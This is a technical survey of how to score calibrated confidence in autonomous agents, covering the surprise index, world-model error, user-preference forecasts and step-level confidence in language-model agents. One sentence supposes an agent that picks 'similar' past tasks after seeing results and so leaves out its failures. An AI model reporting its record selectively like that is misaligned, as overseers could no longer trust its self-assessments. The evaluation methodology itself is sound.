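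The surprise index, one of the measures that Israelsen and colleagues suggest, is the total probability that the model gave to results less likely than the observed one. It runs from 0 for the most surprising result to 1 for the least. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derive an exact formula for normally distributed forecasts. If the forecast for k numbers has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and y is the observed result, then

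SI = P(χ²ₖ > (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)),

where χ²ₖ is a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. They treat all the observations in a run as one long vector, so Σ includes the correlations between steps.

In tests on simulated spacecraft, run in batches of 100, the index averaged 0.5 when the model had the right sensor noise. That is the correct value, because under a correct model of a continuous quantity the index is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The index went to 0 when the real sensor was noisier than the model assumed, and to 1 when it was less noisy.

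A high index therefore does not prove that a model is good, because forecasts that are too wide also produce one. Suppose a model forecasts a single position with the right mean but twice the real standard deviation. The index then averages 0.70 and falls below 0.05 about once in 11,000 steps instead of once in 20. An engineer who tuned a model for the highest index would widen its forecasts without limit. The logarithmic score, by contrast, penalises the doubled standard deviation by 0.32 nats per step.

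The index is more useful for checking whether its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes coverage and bias tests, which identify particular faults, from proper scoring rules, which measure the quality of the whole forecast. Even this check fails for yes/no events. In the steering example, the index is 0.3 after every successful turn and 0 after every miss, whatever the true rate is.

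### Reassessing when something surprising happens

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) used the surprise index to build a model indicator for a wheeled robot. Before each drive, the robot's software simulated the route ten times and fitted a normal distribution to each position coordinate at each moment. During the drive, it compared the real position with these forecasts once a second. The indicator was the lowest surprise index among the three coordinates.

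They tested it over 20 drives in each of three conditions, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. The simulated robot encountered either a zone that slowed and jolted it, or a wall, and the real one encountered either sandbags or a large cardboard box.

| Condition | Average indicator, simulation | Average indicator, laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The model included the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
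| The model omitted the rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| The model omitted the obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The indicator clearly fell when the model was wrong, but the values in the first row are too high for a well-calibrated model. With correct forecasts, the index for each coordinate would average 0.5, so the lowest of the three would average at most 0.5. For a single coordinate, an average of 0.88 would require a forecast about five times as wide as the real spread.

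The excess width probably helped in practice by reducing false alarms. If the forecasts were correct and the three coordinates independent, at least one would fall below 0.05 on 14 per cent of checks, or eight or nine times in a one-minute drive. Each alarm makes the robot recalculate its outcome indicator, which took 46 seconds on average, compared with 0.003 seconds for the surprise check.

Conlon and colleagues also varied the alarm threshold in simulation, on a route with rough ground and a wall. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which took more time but kept the reported outcome indicator closer to their "ground truth", the same indicator recalculated at every step from the same world model. The experiment therefore measured how out of date the reports were. A faulty world model could have made both the reports and the ground truth wrong.

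In ten live demonstrations with a threshold of 0.05, a box blocked the robot's path. The robot stopped and fell behind its forecast positions, which set off the alarm. It then reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor, the paper's first author, steered it around the box, and the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the drive. This worked because the robot's camera had detected the box and the software had added it to the world model. If a robot can't detect the cause of a surprise, its new forecast comes from the same faulty model as the old one.

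In their earlier delivery simulation, Conlon and colleagues set the alarm to respond to unexpected craters and dust within the robot's field of view, so that the robot could react before reaching them. Reassessment helped when the map changed during the run, but made no significant difference over 100 tasks with a fixed map.

### Where an error matters

All these measures treat an error as equally serious wherever it occurs. Suppose each run has ten ordinary turns, where a miss causes a detour that loses 100 points, and one decisive turn, where a miss means capture. Escape is worth 2,000 points more than capture. The true success rate is 0.71 at the ordinary turns and 0.6 at the decisive one. One model predicts a success rate of 0.7 for every turn and another predicts 0.6.

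| | Model that gives 0.7 | Model that gives 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected excess logarithmic score per move | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Forecast risk of capture (the true risk is 40%) | 30% | 40% |
| Error in the forecast total reward | 190 points too high | 110 points too low |

The first model matches the average success rate exactly and scores far better, but it is wrong at the one turn that determines whether the truck gets through. The second model is badly wrong at ten of the eleven turns, where errors matter little, but it correctly forecasts the risk of capture.

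Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give a general formula for the last row. Let r and P be the real rewards and transition probabilities, r̂ and P̂ the modelled ones, and V̂ the model's forecast of the reward still to come. The true expected total minus the forecast is the sum over all steps of the average of

(r − r̂) + (P − P̂)V̂,

taken over the states and actions that the agent really meets. The second term is the difference between the average of V̂ under the real probabilities and under the modelled ones, so an error counts in proportion to how much the possible next states differ in value. For the first model, an error of 0.1 at the decisive turn contributes 200 points, and errors of 0.01 at the ten ordinary turns offset 10 of them.

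They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. They also prove that a model can forecast the right total for every policy even if it assigns zero probability to what really happens next. For example, a model could always put the truck on the wrong side of the street and still forecast the right total, if the side made no difference to the delivery.

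Small errors can also add up over a task. If the rewards are right and no transition probability distribution is off by more than 0.1, their worst-case bound for a ten-step task still allows the forecast total reward to be wrong by 45 per cent of the largest possible total. Typical errors may be smaller, but the bound shows why a tolerance for one-step error can't be applied directly to the whole task.

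### Labels for "good enough"

The easiest label to get is one-step error on held-out logs (logs not used to build the model), because every move supplies an observation. But a score such as 0.696 nats combines the model's error with unavoidable randomness, and the evaluator can't tell from the score alone how much comes from each. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial worlds, limits the excess over the true process's score to 0.04 for the energy score or CRPS, and to 0.03 for the Brier score on first-passage events, such as whether a process reaches a given state by a given time. On real logs, where nobody knows the true process, the evaluator can only measure the excess over the best rival model available. The wrong model in the example above would also pass a one-step test.

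Outcome forecasts are closer to what the dispatcher cares about. The evaluator uses the model to forecast the result of a fixed policy, and labels the model a failure if the forecasts miss by more than a tolerance. This would catch the example model that forecasts a 30 per cent risk of capture when the true risk is 40 per cent. But each run gives only one observation, so detecting the error takes about 136 runs instead of 136 moves. Errors in different parts of the model can also cancel out, and a pass applies only to the policy the agent followed.

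How an evaluator should compare forecasts with results depends on what the forecasts are for. *MA-WAM* (2026) reports that the total rewards its world model predicted rose and fell with the real ones in all 30 test settings, with median rank correlations of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.69 in three families of multi-agent tasks. The paper calls this calibration. But a rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on order, so a model that always predicted 1,000 points too many would score just as well. Order may be enough for choosing between plans, but a dispatcher who requires a minimum reward also needs the predicted amounts to be accurate.

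A third possible label is the measured gap between simulation and reality. The evaluator runs the same policy in both and labels the simulator good enough if the results differ by less than a set amount. The robot experiments show why the evaluator needs the real runs. An alarm that went off when the average indicator fell below 0.5 would have detected the unmodelled rough ground in simulation, where the average was 0.16, but missed the sandbags in the laboratory, where it was 0.60. The two obstacles were not identical, so part of the difference between these averages may reflect the choice of sandbags.

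The most direct label is whether the model leads to good decisions. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, study models that generate a video of what a robot's action would do, which a planner uses to choose between actions. They measure regret, the value lost by not choosing the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. Their method certifies a decision if, for every alternative action that the training data covers well enough,

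predicted gain over the alternative − (model error × gap in data coverage) > −τ,

where τ is the largest acceptable regret. The method estimates the model error on held-out data. The coverage gap is large when the training data rarely contains one of the two actions.

On a simulated block-pushing task, the method certified 22 per cent of decisions. These had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. When Kim and colleagues instead used a standard measure of video quality to choose the same share of decisions to trust, those had a regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the others, so the better-looking videos led to worse choices.

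The method is conservative, though. When the training data covered the actions well, it certified only 37 per cent of decisions, even though the planner's regret was already close to zero. The lack of a certificate is therefore weak evidence that the model is bad. The certificate also doesn't include a probability. An agent could report the probability that its regret is below τ, and an evaluator could grade that with the Brier score.

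Zhu and colleagues use a related label, which records whether a plan proposed with the world model actually improves on a reference plan. In tests on three sets of software tool-use tasks, an agent built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63 per cent of the time on average without a world model and 51 per cent when it always followed one. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time when it followed the world model only if the predicted improvement exceeded a bound on the model's error. The same world model was therefore good enough for some decisions and harmful for others, a difference that a single overall assessment of the model would have hidden.

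Labelling individual decisions also gives an evaluator more labels. An agent that claims a 90 per cent chance that its model is good enough for a road network gets only one label per network, so checking that figure takes many networks. Each label may also require many runs, since measuring a capture rate near 40 per cent with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 384 runs on one network, or 19,200 runs for 50 networks. Regret labels, though, require the results of actions that the agent did not take. A simulator can supply those results, but Kim and colleagues had to estimate them with a separate model for their recordings of real robots.

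### What the logs leave out

Before the truck's first run in a new road network, there are no logs from that network. Logs from other networks can test the steering forecasts, but they give little information about where the gang waits on the new roads. Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the model has properties that safe planning needs, for example whether it contains any plan that lets the truck escape with at least some minimum probability. This check can show that a model is useless, but not that its probabilities are right.

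Later logs also have gaps, because they cover some states much better than others. In the eleven-turn example, 13 runs supply more than 136 moves, but only 13 of those are at the decisive turn, so it takes 136 runs to collect 136 moves there.

The world may change while the log is being collected. If the gang changes its habits every few weeks, a long log mixes old behaviour with new, and a short one has too few moves to detect a moderate error. The surprise index quickly detects a drastic change such as a blocked road, but one missed turn is not enough to show that a success rate has dropped from 0.7 to 0.6.

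Successive moves are also rarely independent. This does little harm when testing whether the model is exactly right, because a correct model's forecast for each move already reflects everything that came before. It matters more when comparing two imperfect models. Suppose rain affects all ten moves in a run, so that the score differences within a run have a correlation of 0.1. The comparison that needed 570 independent moves then needs about 1,080.

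The hardest data to get are about actions the agent never takes. Zhu and colleagues divide an agent's total loss into the part that would remain if it planned with a perfect model and the part due to the model it has. They prove that logs of ordinary operation can't generally separate the two, however many runs they contain. For example, a truck might always take the highway although a side road would be better. Its model may wrongly show the side road as blocked, or its planner may search too few steps ahead to see the advantage and would choose the highway even with a perfect model. In both cases the log contains only highway trips, and the model's forecasts for the highway may be perfect.

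Someone therefore has to try the other actions, and doing so in every position takes a very large number of moves. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples that would certify every sufficiently large improvement at once. For a ten-step task on a network with 13 intersections, 169 joint positions of truck and gang, and five actions in each position, the formula requires over 25,000 samples of every action in every position, or about 22 million moves. Even then, it would certify only plans whose advantage is at least nine tenths of the largest possible total reward. The formula assumes that any position could follow any other, so a real road network would need fewer samples, but probably still too many for a delivery company to collect.

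Targeted trials need much less data. When only 0.5 per cent of the training recordings departed from the robot's default action, Kim and colleagues' planner had a regret of about 0.73. Adding 300 recordings of the missing actions reduced it to 0.30, while adding 300 of the robot's usual behaviour reduced it to 0.38. Choosing the new actions uniformly reduced regret to 0.31, almost as much as targeting them, because nearly every action was missing. For the truck, such trials would mean driving down roads that its planner avoids, and the planner may be right to avoid some of them.

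## Can confidence about the user's intent and about past experience be scored?

An agent computes its outcome and solver indicators from rewards that it can simulate. The intent indicator concerns an earlier step, in which a designer or a language interface turned the user's wishes into states, actions and rewards. Simulation can't test that step, because if the agent's rewards put too little weight on avoiding the gang, every simulated run will repeat the mistake. Israelsen and colleagues remark that standards are harder to find for this part of the process because it depends largely on user intent and designer judgement.

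For the experience indicator, the agent may have plenty of records from its own runs and from other trucks, but the framework has no formula for deciding which past tasks resemble the new one or how much each should count.

Intent has two parts, correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the agent's rewards rank runs in the same order the user would. Coverage is whether the agent's description of the task includes everything that matters to the user.

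### Correctness: forecasting the user's choices

An evaluator can get ground truth for correctness by showing the user two runs and asking which is better. The agent forecasts the answer, and the evaluator uses only pairs that played no part in building the agent's rewards. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, turn rewards into a forecast with the widely used Bradley–Terry model:

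P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))).

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two runs, and β sets how reliably the user picks the run with the higher total. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to pick either run. Only the difference between the rewards affects the choice, so a single reward can't be read as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Since the truck's reward scale is arbitrary, someone also has to estimate β from other comparisons.

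Suppose the agent loses 100 points per step and a further 50 for each step close to the gang. A rival version of the agent loses 200 for each close step. With β = 1/200, they make these forecasts for four held-out pairs in which both routes reach the goal:

| Route A | Route B | User's choice | Forecast for A (50 points) | Forecast for A (200 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, none close | 8 steps, none close | A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
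| 6 steps, 2 close | 8 steps, none close | B | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 5 steps, 1 close | 9 steps, none close | A | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 7 steps, 3 close | 10 steps, none close | B | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The first agent's Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting one half. The rival's score is 0.06. Four pairs are far too few for a real test, but the example shows the kind of error the method can find. The first agent knows about the gang but undervalues avoiding it.

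An agent can also represent uncertainty about its own rewards. Zhou and Biyik's method keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and averages the forecasts those functions produce. If the truck assigned equal probability to 50 and 200 points, it would forecast 0.45 for the second pair.

The score depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. If every pair compared a capture with a safe arrival, almost any reward function would do well. The test should include runs that the planner favours, because a planner searches for high rewards and so tends to find the runs that its reward function overrates. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "driver's test" that checks an agent's values against a human's with as few queries as possible, and proves that under some conditions a fixed number of queries is enough for infinitely many test environments.

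The intent indicator concerns the rewards as a whole, so a score for individual choices doesn't score the indicator. The evaluator could define success as agreement with at least 90 per cent of a user's choices, and ask the agent for the probability of reaching that level. Each user then supplies only one label, and with 100 comparisons per user the measured agreement has a standard error of about three percentage points. Checking the indicator therefore takes many users and many comparisons from each.

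### Users who waver, change their minds or see only a summary

If a dispatcher picks route A seven times in ten when asked the same question repeatedly, even the correct forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A poor score may therefore be due to the user's inconsistency. Asking some questions again later, with the two routes in the opposite order, would show how inconsistent the user is.

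Another approach is to ask several people and treat the share who chose each answer as the label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with four public datasets that have several judgements per comparison. But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that the true share remains unknown, and that having few annotators adds an error that no model can remove. With three annotators and a true share of 0.7, a perfect forecast would typically appear to be off by 26 percentage points. The share also describes a group rather than a particular user. Most bakery owners may prefer the faster route even if the owner of this truck always prefers the safer one.

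Users can also change their minds. A dispatcher may want speed in the morning and caution after a robbery that afternoon. An agent that correctly forecast the morning's choices did not misunderstand the dispatcher. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether to score the agent against what the user wanted when the truck left or what the user thinks when it returns. Building the rewards from earlier comparisons and testing them on later ones would show how quickly the rewards go out of date.

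Users' answers also depend on what they see. Someone who reads only the summary "arrived in eight steps, load intact" can't object that the truck drove across a lawn. Zhou and Biyik's experiments use partial trajectories, and a detour may look pointless in a clip that ends before the gang appears. An evaluator could have users judge some pairs twice, first from the summary and then from the full recording, and score the two sets of answers separately.

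### How well calibrated are learned preferences?

Most of the recent evidence comes from reward models for language models, which predict which written answer people will prefer. Some are not very accurate. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices, leaving out ties. A public model picked the human favourite in 57 per cent of 195 coding comparisons and 71 per cent of 120 mathematics comparisons. A proprietary model did so in 74 and 88 per cent, respectively. The public model would need an average confidence of 57 per cent in its picks to be calibrated on the coding questions.

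Training can improve calibration. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline language model had an expected calibration error of 26.7 per cent on the RewardBench benchmark. A reward model trained to output probabilities had an error of 10.6 per cent, and a further training method reduced this to 5.2 per cent. However, the labels were grades of quality (bad, normal or good) verified by GPT-4o and humans, so the test measured agreement about quality more than the ability to predict a particular user's choices.

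*WildReward* (2026) fits a two-parameter map from score differences to probabilities on half of the data and tests it on the other half. It reports an error below 3 per cent for pairs of answers. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the map would work for new users or new tasks.

Here too, a forecast can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes every comparison in both orders, with opposite labels, so that the order can't affect the result. On such a set, always forecasting one half gives a calibration error of exactly zero.

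*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained language models to match the distribution of people's preferences and reported both kinds of measure. The Brier score worked better as a training reward than the logarithmic score, possibly because the logarithmic score's heavy penalties for extreme errors made training unstable. One model, Gemma-2-9B, had a mean squared error of 0.076, which is a typical gap of 28 percentage points between forecast and label, though some of that gap may be noise in the labels.

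Forecasts seem least reliable where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the rank correlation between one reward model's scores and human scores fell from 0.25 on all 500 items to 0.11 on a more contested subset. Some of this drop is probably unavoidable, because average human scores may differ little from one contested item to another.

There is less evidence about agents that act. Zhou and Biyik report that their method is at least as well calibrated as four alternatives on simulated control tasks. The labels can come from a person or from a simulated annotator that chooses according to the task's true reward. Good calibration against the simulated annotator would not show that the method works with people who choose inconsistently or care about something the simulator leaves out.

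### Coverage: what the description leaves out

Suppose the truck's state consists of its own position and the gang's. The bakery's owner also cares about not waking the neighbours, but the state doesn't include the time of day, so the agent can't distinguish a run at 3 a.m. from one along the same roads at 9 a.m. If the evaluator generates the comparisons from the agent's description of the state, the owner can't distinguish the two runs either. The agent could then forecast all of the owner's choices perfectly without anyone learning that the hour matters.

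Full recordings help only partly. The owner might now choose the morning run nine times in ten, while the agent, which sees no difference between the runs, gives each a probability of one half. If the morning run is A as often as it is B, that forecast is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.25, whereas a forecaster who knew the hour of each run could expect 0.09. But an evaluator who doesn't already suspect that the hour matters can't know that 0.09 was possible, and may conclude that the owner is indecisive.

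Repeating the questions can distinguish between these explanations. If the owner keeps making the same choice between runs that the agent considers identical, the description must be missing something. This test detects only differences that appear in the recordings and vary between the tested runs, and it doesn't identify the missing variable.

Israelsen and colleagues say that a coverage indicator should rise when a designer adds a relevant variable and fall when the designer removes one. It should also have the same value for equivalent descriptions, such as a map with street names and the same map with grid coordinates. They know of no technique that can establish whether a description can express all of a user's goals and actually does.

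Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, carried out something close to the deletion test. Twelve people pushed a robot arm that was carrying a cup, in order to change its height above the table, its distance from a person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then recalculated the robot's confidence with different sets of variables, so that the robot sometimes lacked the one the person was trying to change. They estimated its confidence as

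β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the variables the robot knows, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on human effort. If someone twists the cup upright and the robot knows only about height, the twist looks like a very inefficient way to change the height, so confidence is low. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant variable (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

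The method can produce too much confidence or too little. In another test, twelve people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no variable for distance from the body. From one starting position, some of their movements also avoided a laptop, which the robot could represent, and it became highly confident that they were protecting the laptop. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, which the robot could also represent, they lowered it gradually, although the robot's formula required them to lower it at once. Single demonstrations therefore gave unclear results, but all twelve together identified the right goal.

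Bobu and colleagues had ground truth because they told people what to care about. They used these known cases to convert β̂ into a probability that the robot's variables could explain a correction, and an evaluator could grade that probability with the Brier score on corrections from new people. But the test can include only omissions that somebody has thought of. A truck that becomes less confident when a designer deletes the gang's position may stay just as confident when the designer deletes the time of day. The group's earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), says that a robot should ideally identify missing variables, but its method only makes the robot learn less from input it can't explain.

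User complaints are another partial label. The agent could forecast the chance that a user who watches the next 20 full recordings will object to something its description doesn't cover. An objection shows a gap in the description, but the lack of one may just mean that the user didn't notice.

### Experience: forecasting an unfamiliar family of tasks

The experience indicator is easier to test, because the ground truth is ordinary task results. The agent uses its records to forecast how often it will succeed at a new kind of task, such as deliveries in a city it has never visited, and then does the tasks. The Brier score can grade the forecast for each run, and squared error can grade the forecast of the success rate.

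A forecast based on past experience should be compared with one that ignores the records. In the earlier ambush case, suppose the agent's model gives a 90 per cent chance of success, while another company's trucks have succeeded on 60 per cent of similar runs. If the true rate is 65 per cent, the expected Brier score is 0.29 for the model's forecast and 0.23 for a forecast of 60 per cent based on the other company's record. An evaluator could also use such scores to choose how much weight to give past tasks, by trying several weights on earlier families and testing the best one on later families.

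The choice of task family determines what the result means. New road networks from the same random generator test whether the agent can forecast how it will do on more tasks of the same kind. Larger networks test whether it can account for how difficulty grows with size, and a gang with new habits tests whether it recognizes when its records no longer apply. Switching the cargo from doughnuts to bread tests very little, since Israelsen and colleagues note that such a change does not fundamentally alter the difficulty. The evaluator should choose the families before seeing any results, because an agent allowed to decide afterwards which tasks were "similar" could leave out its failures.

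The evaluator also has to keep whole families, such as cities, out of the records. If it sets aside random runs, many will come from cities where the agent has already driven. A thousand runs in one new city give only one observation of how well experience transfers to new cities. The evaluator therefore needs many cities, just as a test of the model indicator needs many road networks.

### A single overall indicator

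Israelsen and colleagues suggest that an overall indicator could be a list of all five values or the lowest of them, possibly adjusted for dependencies between indicators. With a list, each value can still have its own test. The minimum is a single number, but it compares values on different scales, since the outcome indicator ranges from −1 to 1 and the solver indicator from 0 to 2.

Suppose the outcome indicator is 0.3, which is favourable, and the solver indicator is 0.4, which means the solver is much worse than the trusted one. The minimum is 0.3, from the outcome indicator. Subtracting 1 from the solver indicator would put both on a scale from −1 to 1, and the minimum would then be −0.6, from the solver indicator, even though nothing about the truck had changed.

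Expressing every indicator as a probability would not solve the problem. If each of five conditions has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 59 per cent if they are independent, and can be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent if they are not. The minimum of the five probabilities, 90 per cent, is the top of that range. To score a forecast that all five conditions hold, an evaluator would also need a label for each condition, including coverage.

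It would be more practical for the agent to forecast the probability that the user, after seeing the full record of the run, accepts the result. The evaluator would then score this forecast with the Brier score. A bad plan, a wrong model or a misunderstood wish would count against the agent if it led to a result that the user rejected, but a faulty solver that happened to produce an accepted result would not count against it.

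This makes the overall figure a probability of success, which doesn't reflect the margin. An evaluator who cares about the margin can ask for a second forecast with a stricter standard, such as acceptance with ten minutes to spare. A dispatcher couldn't use either forecast to work out which part of the agent to repair.

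## How is confidence scored at each step of a language-model agent?

An evaluator can look for the truck's faulty part by replacing its solver or its world model. A language-model agent usually has no separate parts to replace, because one network chooses the actions, predicts their effects and reports the confidence. The evaluator can still divide the agent's work into steps and ask for a confidence figure at each one. The meaning of each figure depends on the result the evaluator compares it with.

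### How the agent works and where its confidence comes from

Suppose the bakery uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent is built around a language model, a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model receives the customer's message and a list of tools. It writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a search of the order database. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result, called an observation, to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes the next step, and this repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. When a tool fetches documents for the model to read, this is called retrieval.

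The confidence figure can come from four sources.

- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a percentage and the model writes one, which costs a line of text per step.
- **Token probabilities.** The network gave a probability to every token it wrote, and software can average them. The average mostly reflects the wording, so it can be high for a fluent but useless command. A variant asks the model whether its action is right and reads off the probability of "true".
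- **Agreement between samples.** The model writes the step several times, and software measures how often the versions agree. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, k samples at each of T steps take about k × T generations. Repeating a whole run can also change the world. Ten runs of the refund agent might pay the customer ten times.
- **A trained predictor.** A separate model learns from past runs with known results, using the network's internal activity or other features of the run.

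In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these sources and proposed a method that needs no training. Before each action, a language model acting as critic estimates the probability that the action will advance the task. After each run, a model judges which steps helped, and the software stores those judgements. The software then gives the critic similar past steps, good and bad, before the critic scores a new one.

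On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and critic, average token probability had a Brier score of 0.691. The probability of "true" scored 0.394, confidence stated after explicit reasoning scored 0.404, and the new method scored 0.206. That is a large improvement, but in one of their tests on Mind2Web only 19.4 per cent of steps counted as productive. A constant forecast of 0.194 would have scored 0.156. The method's AUROC was 0.704, so it ranked steps fairly well, but its probabilities were still poorly calibrated. (The constant forecast has an advantage, since someone has to label steps to find the rate, and the new method uses no such labels.)

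### Three labels for the same step

Suppose the refund agent mistypes an order number and the search returns nothing. The agent then corrects the number, searches again, and gives the customer the right refund. The step label determines whether the first search should have received low confidence.

| Step label | What a confidence of 0.7 means | Who or what supplies the label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
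| The step met its local goal | Seven in ten such steps do what they should | Human experts, a language-model judge, a rule, or a planner that knows the solution | A judgement for every step |
| The whole task succeeded | Seven in ten runs that reach such a point end in success | Whoever or whatever grades the finished task | One label per run, shared by all its steps |
| Share of repeated continuations that succeed | The agent would succeed seven times in ten if it restarted from here | Further runs of the agent from the same point | Many extra runs, in an environment that can be reset |

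The mistyped search gets 0 under the first label and 1 under the second. Under the third it might get 0.9, because the agent usually notices such mistakes.

People can label individual steps, but they don't always agree. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled each step of a set of tool-using runs. They agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. An agent that matched one expert's labels perfectly would therefore disagree with the other's on about one step in nine.

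Labelling steps by rule takes less effort, but the rules are often too strict. On Mind2Web, Zeng and colleagues compared each action with a recorded reference, so a different action that would also have worked counted as a failure. They then had a language model label the steps more leniently, allowing exploration and alternative routes. The two sets of labels agreed on 74 to 82 per cent of steps in the two benchmarks for which the paper reports a comparison.

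The choice of labels can decide which method looks better. On live web tasks with GPT-5.4, the probability of "true" scored better than average token probability under the rule-based labels (0.415 against 0.508, where lower is better). Under the lenient labels, average token probability scored better (0.263 against 0.377). Both methods rated the same actions, and each method's forecasts were the same under both sets of labels.

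Hathidara (2026) argues in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined in long tasks, which have many valid paths, and instead labels each step with the outcome of the whole task. This label is easy to obtain, but it counts a good step as a failure if the agent goes wrong later. The confidence score at each step is therefore a forecast of whether the whole task will succeed, given the steps so far. If a run has 50 steps, they all share one outcome, so an evaluator who treats them as 50 independent observations will report margins of error that are far too small. Lin and colleagues recommend resampling whole runs.

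Repeated continuations reduce the luck in the label. If the agent forecasts f, the true chance of success from that point is p, and m continuations are run independently, the expected squared gap between f and the share that succeed is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)/m.

Scoring against the task outcome is the case where m is 1. When p is 0.5, luck adds 0.25 to the score with one continuation and 0.025 with ten. Math-Shepherd, a method that Lin and colleagues describe, labels the steps of mathematical solutions this way.

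Ten continuations after every step of a 20-step run would take about 1,900 further steps if each continuation also ended at step 20. The label applies only to the agent that made the continuations, since a better agent might recover more often. But it can show the effect of a single step. If the share of successful continuations falls from 0.8 before a step to 0.3 after it, the step made success less likely, through either the agent's choice or the tool's reply.

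### Why good step scores don't give a good task score

Multiplying the confidences of an agent's steps can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even when each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a task that has two steps and succeeds only if both do. Both steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin, so each succeeds half the time, and a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

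The average step scores are identical in the two cases, so no amount of scoring single steps can tell them apart. What differs is the covariance, which measures how far the steps succeed together more often than chance would suggest. If Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 for a successful step and 0 for a failed one, with success rates p₁ and p₂, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

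where ρ is the correlation between the steps. The covariance is 0.25 when both steps need heads and −0.25 when they need opposite sides.

When a task has two reliable steps, the product of their success rates can't be far from the task's true success rate. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the product is 81 per cent and the true rate must lie between 80 and 90 per cent. For 20 steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the product is 36 per cent, but the true rate could be anything from 0 to 95 per cent. With more than two steps, even knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine the true rate.

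Multiplication works if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. For the coin, the second factor is then 1 or 0 instead of 0.5. But only runs without an earlier failure can test such a forecast. If 5 per cent of the remaining runs fail at each step, only 8 per cent of the original runs are left to test the forecast for the fiftieth step.

Lin and colleagues measured how errors cluster within runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks such as finding and moving objects. A planner that knew how to solve each task labelled a step correct if it didn't lengthen the shortest remaining plan. For one model, the product of the success rates of the first 20 steps was 0.490, but the actual chance of completing them without an error was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low because errors tended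 to occur in the same runs.

Overconfidence can push a product of stated confidences the other way, and by a larger amount. In another of their experiments, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and rose to 0.36 to 0.53 when the researchers multiplied the confidences. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence on single questions accounted for a shift of 0.468, while dependence between the errors accounted for only 0.048.

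The product rule also assumes that a single failed step ruins the task, which is wrong when the agent can recover. Suppose each of the refund agent's searches has an independent 80 per cent chance of working, and the agent can try twice. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.64, the chance that both searches work. But the agent needs only one to work, and the chance that at least one does is 0.96.

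In ALFWorld, agents often repaired their first error but rarely completed the task. In about 60 per cent of runs with an error, the agent got back to a position at least as close to the goal as before, but only 10 per cent of those runs succeeded for one model and 8 per cent for the other. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps that agents used to undo the damage. Tasks can also fail without any labelled error, because a step that achieves nothing still counts as correct. The published rates imply that this happened in roughly 70 of the first model's 249 failed runs.

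One proposed remedy is to count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. Lin and colleagues claim that this solves the composition problem, but it fixes only one of the two coin cases. When the steps need opposite sides of the coin, the first step now always counts as a failure, which removes the contradiction. When both steps need heads, each label is still 1 half the time, so multiplying the two probabilities still gives 0.25, although the task succeeds with probability 0.5. It is better not to multiply at all, because under this label the last step's forecast is already a forecast for the task. The label is also hard to obtain, because nobody can see during a run whether the task can still succeed.

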